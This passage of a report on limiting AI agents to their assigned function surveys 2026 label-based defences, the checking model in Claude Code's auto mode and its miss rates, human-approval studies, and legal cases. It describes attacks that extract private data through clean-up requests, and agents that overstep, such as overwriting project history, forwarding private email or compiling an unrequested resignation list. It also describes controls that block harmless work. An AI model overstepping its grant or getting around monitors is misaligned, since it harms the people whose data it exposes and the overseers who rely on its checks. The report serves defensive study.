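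Their own system, Prudentia, adds to Fides by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so it can look for a compliant plan. It completed up to 9% more tasks than Fides without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Part of the reduction comes from letting users approve data instead of actions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once, and the agent can then do all ten. But a user who vouches for a malicious email also approves everything on its list. The tests involved no attacks and assumed that people would approve the calls in successful runs, so they don't measure this risk.

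Labels tend to accumulate as agents combine data, a problem known as label creep. This is why draft 3 of the travel assistant's rule blocked a harmless question about hotel rates. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated different arrangements of agents and tools. Some arrangements spread labels much less than others, but no design choice fully prevented the loss of useful work. A person or program therefore has to remove labels that no longer belong.

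*Sightline* (2026) automates this by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call. For an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, compared with 38.3% for the closest competing method. In 3.9% of runs, it missed an input that mattered.

### Newer label systems

Several 2026 systems extend labels to situations that CaMeL handled poorly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) connects several CaMeL agents and sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. It also lists remaining weaknesses. The interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. An agent that keeps retrying may learn something about protected data from each refusal. Untrusted data can also steer a plan towards one of its permitted branches, which changes what the agent does without breaking a rule.

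*SPA* (2026) handles conditions more strictly. If a step runs only because of something in a confidential file, the step inherits the file's restrictions. SPA checks the whole plan before running it and keeps labels between requests, so an agent can't remove them by waiting for a new task. Marking such steps would restrict the scheduling assistant's offers when they depend on the reasons for busy slots. It could also restrict honest offers, because no check of single runs can reliably tell the two kinds of offer apart.

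Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied attacks that extract private data from an agent through ordinary conversation. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented facts about someone's health and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent reveals which facts are true by refusing to delete them. Three such attacks leaked 43.8–75.6% of the private items from an agent with detailed written instructions to check for consent. The attacks those instructions were written to stop leaked 1.9–3.0%.

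FlowSeal labels records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share, whether or not the agent recognizes a privacy question. In its developers' tests, it held leaks to 0–3.3% across eight attacks. Agents with FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences.

FlowSeal still uses a language model to decide whether an output reveals a protected record. But that model receives only the records and the output, not the conversation, so an attacker has less opportunity to manipulate it. A company could use a similar reviewer to enforce "do not assess any individual", but the reviewer would have to detect a new judgment about someone, which is harder than detecting a known record. Shim and colleagues also leave protection against planted instructions to other defences.

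### A model that judges each action

In Claude Code's auto mode, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including earlier ones. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, which may contain planted instructions, and a separate filter scans those results before they reach the agent. Anthropic found that the checking model did worse on overeager actions when it received all the removed text. Without that text, though, its input may not show where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the checking model can't determine whether the agent found that name or made it up.

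The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. In the second stage, most false alarms disappear, but so do some correct ones:

| | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (of 52 real cases) | Data theft missed (of 1,000 invented cases) |
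|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The checking model checks the blocking rules first, then the exceptions, and then what the user authorized. Its instructions tell it to consider an action's real effect instead of the wording of the command. It treats a chain of commands as one action and evaluates scripts that the agent writes and runs. It can therefore judge some combined actions without a written rule for each.

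The miss rate is uncertain because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but mistook approval of something related for consent to the action itself. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Approving one action also doesn't authorize the next similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this error with better instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. The same error could let the resignation list through, because a request for a travel report authorizes the assistant to use the same staff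 records.

Most blocks would probably still be mistakes, because overreach is rare. If 10 of every 10,000 calls overreached, for example, auto mode would block about 8 of them and 40 harmless calls at the published rates. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, since the agent looks for another way to continue.

Anthropic has since given the checking model more information, such as whether code is about to go to a public or a private site. The model missed 12% of the artificial attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into coding sessions before these changes, and 7% afterwards.

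Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions. Anthropic reports that all 720 attempts failed against the newest Claude models in auto mode. With auto mode off, 0.09% succeeded, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. A checking model made a bigger difference in the same test for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer.

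### Human approval

Anthropic reports a 97% approval rate for single actions in Claude Code. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97 of 100 requests if only three were bad. Testing whether users are careless requires showing them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic ran this study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

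| | Dangerous commands blocked (of 1,053) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | 937 | 89% |

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

The testers also became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because even the early rate was low.

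Anthropic had an interest in the study's outcome because it sells auto mode and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't give the number of harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study. The results from flagged sessions in real use also favour auto mode, but they have some of the same problems.

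Each tester judged a single command that was clearly dangerous by itself. The study therefore doesn't show how well people or auto mode notice when a series of harmless-looking steps leads to something like the resignation list. Anthropic still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Security systems often treat human approval as a safe fallback. Muruaga's smaller loss of useful work depends on simulated approvals, and the savings in Prudentia depend on people approving the right calls. If real approvers resemble the testers, those approvals add little protection. Silverlock compares the problem to Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that users learned to ignore it. Silverlock proposes that people approve the permissions for a type of task and a few high-risk actions, and that software handle everything else.

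### Scoring safety and useful work together

Most of these studies report blocked harm and completed work separately, so their results may not show how often a system does both in the same scenario. A system that blocks the harmful act in half of all scenarios and completes the useful work in half may do both in half of them or in none.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, published in October, propose a joint score. Each test pairs a forbidden use of data with a required one in the same scenario:

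C = (1 − D) × A

D is 1 if the forbidden use happens and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the required use succeeds and 0 if it fails. A system that refuses everything and one that allows everything both score 0. For the travel assistant, a test could pair sending the totals to the head of finance with sending the resignation list to the managers.

In one experiment, several agents each held part of a protected record. For example, one agent might have "12" and another "34", which together make the access code 1234. The software allowed 413 of 480 forbidden uses when it checked each part separately and none when it checked the parts together. Checking them together did not reduce authorized use, as the agents supplied 459 of 480 authorized records under both methods.

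Zhang and colleagues also tested a filter that recognized sensitive content only by type. It withheld most of the forbidden values but never scored a joint success, because it couldn't distinguish a record the agent was allowed to share from a similar one it wasn't. The joint score rose from zero to about 99% when the software identified each record, looked up its permission and enforced the result. But the test counted only word-for-word disclosure. The resignation list would be harder to catch, because it's a new document and there is no original to compare it with.

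When language models wrote the messages that carried the parts, the software blocked every forbidden use, but the agents delivered only 15 of 60 authorized records. In another test, splitting a record among many agents left the software unable to identify it in 19 of 168 cases, and the software let those requests through by default. Blocking whatever it can't identify would be safer, but would also stop authorized uses.

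Controls can sometimes raise an agent's success rate on useful tasks. In 24 tasks based on AgentDojo, they reduced forbidden actions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 21 to none and raised the number of successful tasks from 9 to 21. In one task, the agent created the right lunch appointment with and without the controls, but without them it also forwarded a private email, so the benchmark counted the task as a failure. With or without the controls, the agent made exactly the required tool call in only five of the 24 tasks, which suggests that the success rate rose mainly because the controls prevented extra actions. In an exploratory test with a Qwen model, the controls also blocked the forbidden actions but lowered the success rate. Zhang and colleagues have not yet compared their system with other defences on the joint score.

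## What legal force does a limit on function have?

When an agent goes beyond its function and no software stops it, the legal consequences depend on the field of law. US computer-misuse law largely ignores limits on why someone uses their access, while such limits are central to European data protection law. Under contract law, a company may have to honour a deal that it had forbidden its agent to make. Most official guidance written for agents is not legally binding.

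### Computer misuse and Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or "exceeds authorized access". Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had valid credentials for a database of licence plates. In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered him about $5,000 to look up a plate. He ran the search, although his training had covered the rule against using the database for personal reasons. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

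In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as particular files or databases. Someone who takes information from a folder they may open doesn't violate the statute, even if they take it for a forbidden purpose, but someone who takes anything from a folder they have no access to does. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

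The main argument was over the word "so" in the statute's definition of exceeding authorized access, which covers obtaining information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering any circumstance that limits a person's right to the information, including an employer's rule about purpose. The Court read it as referring to the method the definition had just described, which is using a computer that the person may access. Under the Court's reading, employees who may ask for paper copies of personnel files still break the law if they download those files when they are closed to them on the computer.

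The statute's history supported the Court's reading. The 1984 version expressly covered people who used their access for unauthorized purposes, and Congress later removed the reference to purpose. The Court also worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for any employee to read the news on a computer reserved for business. Under that reading, guilt could also depend on whether the employer had phrased its rule as a limit on "use" or on "access".

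Justice Thomas argued in dissent that property law has always made permission depend on circumstances. A valet may take a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. His argument is close to the idea behind a functional grant, but the majority rejected it as a reading of this statute.

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant for the resignation list in order to sell it to a recruiter. If both the employee and the assistant are allowed to open the calendars, the bad purpose doesn't make their access a violation of the CFAA. But if the calendar service withholds private appointments and the employee has the assistant fetch them with a colleague's credential, that access is unauthorized under the CFAA.

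The law is unclear in a third case, where the grant includes the rule "read only entries marked as trips" but the calendar service returns every entry. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies can too. A written limit on which records the assistant may open could therefore matter under the CFAA. The rule "Do not assess any individual" almost certainly could not, because it limits only what the assistant does with records it may open.

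*Van Buren* leaves this kind of misuse mainly to other law. The company can dismiss the employee for breaking its policy, or sue over a broken promise of confidentiality. It can't discipline the assistant, but if nobody asked for the list, the company might have a claim against the assistant's supplier, depending heavily on what the supplier promised in its contract.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that shops for someone may need permission from both the user who holds the account and the shop that runs the website. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can act inside a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to interact with the store, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

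In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. It also alleged that when it blocked the assistant, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sued in November. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

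Amazon won at first. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", according to Courthouse News, and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site. An earlier decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to support her ruling. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that decision held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

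On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on agents under the CFAA, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Its reasoning turned on how Comet works:

1. The user gives the assistant a task on Amazon's site.
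2. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshots and send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the court described Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges were also concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

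The court did not decide that a user's permission overrides a platform's refusal. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the opinion: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) for what the assistant does, and said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks what this means for those users, since they are now the ones who "accessed" the site.

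Terms of service can have legal force. In an earlier case, the Ninth Circuit held that the data company hiQ did not violate the CFAA by collecting public profiles from LinkedIn. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The Amazon case is still going on. On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear it, according to FindLaw. On September 10, the court rejected the company's latest attempt to block the assistant (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon also amended its lawsuit. At a November 20 hearing, the trial judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By December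 1, a judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August ruling concerned one technical design, so a court could still rule differently on an agent that contacts a shop from its developer's own servers.

A functional grant such as "Buy one pair of socks on Amazon for under $20" shows what the user allowed, but it can't give Amazon's permission, which is separate. A grant may help a user whose agent ignores it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes only intentional access, so a user who had written "do not use Amazon" would have good evidence that they never intended the agent to visit the site.

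### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the purposes for which personal data may be used, a question that *Van Buren* excludes from the CFAA. Under Article 5(1)(b), organizations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This principle, called purpose limitation, applies even to people who already hold the data lawfully.

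Suppose the company with the office assistant employs people in Dublin. It has told them that it uses calendars to arrange meetings and expense claims to reimburse travel. Matching calendars to claims for a cost report is a new purpose for the calendars, and so is predicting resignations. A new purpose can still be lawful. Unless the employees have consented or a suitable law provides for the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the company to consider whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and lists five factors to take into account.

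| Factor in Article 6(4) | Travel report | Resignation list |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Fairly close, since the company needs to account for the trips it pays for | Weak, since arranging meetings has little to do with predicting who will leave |
| Context in which the company collected the data | Staff expect the finance department to total travel costs | Staff depend on their employer and don't expect it to study their appointments |
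| Nature of the data | Mostly dates, places and amounts | Private appointments that may point to illness |
| Possible consequences for staff | Few, if the report merges small departments | A missed promotion or a manager's distrust |
| Safeguards | The report contains only totals | The list names people and goes to their managers |

The travel report probably passes, especially if the assistant sees only entries marked as trips. The resignation list almost certainly fails. Consent is unlikely to make it lawful, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The list may also break the separate rules on health data in Article 9. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the extra protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, and a run of medical appointments does this.

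The company might reply that it never chose this purpose, since the assistant produced the list without being asked. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", the party that determines why and how to process personal data. The prediction of resignations may have had no controller if nobody decided to make it.

This argument is weak. The company decided to run the assistant on its personnel records, and the GDPR requires it to take suitable measures and to be able to demonstrate compliance. In the *Deutsche Wohnen* case in 2023, the Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent violation, but that its managers need not have known about it. The law is unsettled on how this applies to an inference that a language model makes unprompted. But after so many published reports of agents doing more than they were asked, a company would have trouble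 arguing that the list was unforeseeable.

A written grant can help the company show that it specified a purpose and told the assistant to keep to it. The grant can't replace what the company told staff when it collected the data. If the head of finance added "rank staff by likelihood of resigning" to the grant, the assistant would have the company's permission, but the ranking would still be unlawful.

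### Apparent authority

In agency law, a limit can be valid between principal and agent and still have no effect on outsiders. Unlike express and implied authority, apparent authority depends on what an outsider sees. Under section 2.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, apparent authority exists when the outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations", meaning the principal's words or conduct.

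Suppose a clerk has booked hotel rooms for a company for a year, and the company has paid every bill, some as high as $8,000. The company then lowers the clerk's limit to $5,000 without telling the hotel, and the clerk books $7,000 worth of rooms. The company probably has to pay for the booking even though it had forbidden it, because its past conduct gave the hotel good reason to think the clerk was authorized to make it. The result would be different if the hotel had only the clerk's word, or if the booking were for $70,000. The company may be able to recover its loss from the clerk.

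It is unclear whether the same rule applies if the clerk is an AI agent. The best reason to apply it is that the hotel is in the same position either way. The hotel can't see the functional grant, while the company can test its agent, limit its budget and tell the hotel about a change. If secret limits bound outsiders, the company could keep the bookings it liked and disown the others. The Restatement's definition also covers an "agent or other actor", which could include software.

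But the Restatement's commentary says that a computer program can't legally be an agent, because an agent has to be a person. The commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. Language models also complicate the test of reasonable belief, because a hotel may know that such agents make mistakes, or may itself have planted text that led the agent to overspend.

A court's refusal to treat software as an agent doesn't necessarily help the company. If the assistant is only a tool, the court could attribute the booking directly to the company, as if an employee had pressed the wrong button. Apparent authority would at least require the court to ask whether the hotel reasonably believed the assistant was authorized. Contract law would still give the company some protection, since a party generally can't take advantage of an offer it knows to be a mistake.

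Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. A company therefore can't get out of a booking its agent made just because no employee saw it. The section doesn't specify what happens when an agent exceeds an internal limit.

Two well-known decisions held businesses to the results of their software without relying on apparent authority. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the policy on another page of its website didn't allow this. A British Columbia tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation, a claim about careless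 false statements. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot could change the airline's policy or make a contract.

After a technical fault, trading programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange traded at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court held that the exchange had no right to reverse them and that the contracts were not void for mistake. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew, because the programs always gave the same output for the same input. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, since its developer often can't predict what it will agree to.

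The same problem can arise at home. When Muse agreed to sell Matt Robb's keyboard, the buyer could not have known that Robb expected to approve the deal first. A dispute over the sale would probably depend on what the buyer saw, with little weight given to Robb's private expectations.

### Official and industry guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice about agents, but most of it creates no legal duties. The draft US concept paper by Booth and colleagues drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), describes its subject as how to "identify, manage, and authorize access and actions taken by software agents". (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper used "AI".) The project covers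 actions as well as access, so it addresses at least part of what a functional grant does. It has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more. Practical guidelines may follow, but they would be voluntary unless a contract or another rule required them.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Its first recommendation is to "assess and bound the risks upfront", partly by limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. It also recommends human approval at important points. The framework comes closer to a functional grant than NIST's project does, but it is voluntary. Organizations remain responsible for their agents under Singapore's ordinary laws.

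The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published a report on agentic AI the same month. The office warned that organizations may accommodate open-ended tasks by defining purposes too broadly, and that agents may infer sensitive facts by accident. The report isn't legally binding, but the UK's version of the GDPR is, so a purpose like "help with office work" could cause legal trouble.

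The EU's AI Act is binding, though it takes effect in stages, and it has no separate rules for agents. It relies heavily on a system's "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as set out in materials such as its instructions. Companies that use high-risk systems must follow those instructions. A system intended to evaluate workers' performance and behaviour is generally high-risk, but one intended to total travel costs normally isn't. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. A company that deliberately started using its assistant for resignation lists would risk taking on those duties. It is much less clear that an assistant changes its own intended purpose by making one such list unprompted.

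None of these documents contains a rule that forbids particular combinations of permitted calls. A risk catalogue from FINOS, an industry foundation for open-source software in finance, describes the problem more directly. FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass* lists "tool chain privilege escalation", in which an agent chains authorized calls to reach a result that those authorizations shouldn't permit. In its example, a risk-assessment agent combines several read-only services and produces an unauthorized decision or collection of data. The entry also lists "cross-API correlation", where an agent combines information from several authorized services. (An API is an interface through which programs use a service.)

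These entries describe derived actions well, although "escalation" and "bypass" are misleading names for some of them. The agent in the example gains no new privilege and doesn't get around any existing control, so a bank that searched its logs for broken controls would find none.

FINOS can't impose duties on banks, but it points out that an agent that skips an approval or breaks the separation of duties may cause a bank to violate binding rules, such as US requirements for internal financial controls. Someone who sues a bank for negligence could also cite the FINOS catalogue as evidence that the industry knew about the risk. The bank could respond that a voluntary catalogue doesn't define reasonable care.

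### When a written grant changes the outcome

The table applies these rules to six possible disputes. The results are likely rather than certain, since few courts have ruled on agents and each result depends on the details of the contract.

| Dispute | Likely effect of a written functional grant |
|---|---|
| The company disciplines an employee who asked the assistant for the resignation list | Strong, if the employee knew about the grant and had a duty to follow it |
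| The company sues a supplier whose agent exceeded a limit | Strong if the supplier promised in its contract to enforce the limit, otherwise weak |
| Prosecutors charge an employee under the CFAA | None for a limit on use, uncertain for a written limit on which records the assistant may open |
| Amazon objects to a user's shopping agent | Doesn't replace Amazon's permission, but may show that the user never intended the visit |
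| A hotel demands payment for a booking above the internal limit | None, unless the hotel knew or should have known about the limit |
| A data protection authority investigates the resignation list | Doesn't make the list lawful, but may reduce a fine |

A grant can also hurt the company that wrote it. Suppose the company forbids its assistant to assess individuals, but installs nothing to enforce the ban and never reads the logs. The ban shows that the company foresaw the resignation list. European authorities consider negligence and the precautions a company took when they set a fine, so an unenforced ban could count against the company.

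The company can easily strengthen some limits by telling the people they affect. If it has told the hotel that bookings above $5,000 need a manager's confirmation, the hotel can't reasonably believe that the assistant may book $7,000 of rooms alone. The company doesn't have to send the hotel the whole grant, which might reveal confidential details about its staff or systems. The notice would protect the company only against hotels that received it, so a company whose agent deals with strangers would need to state the limit in every order or enforce it before the order goes out.
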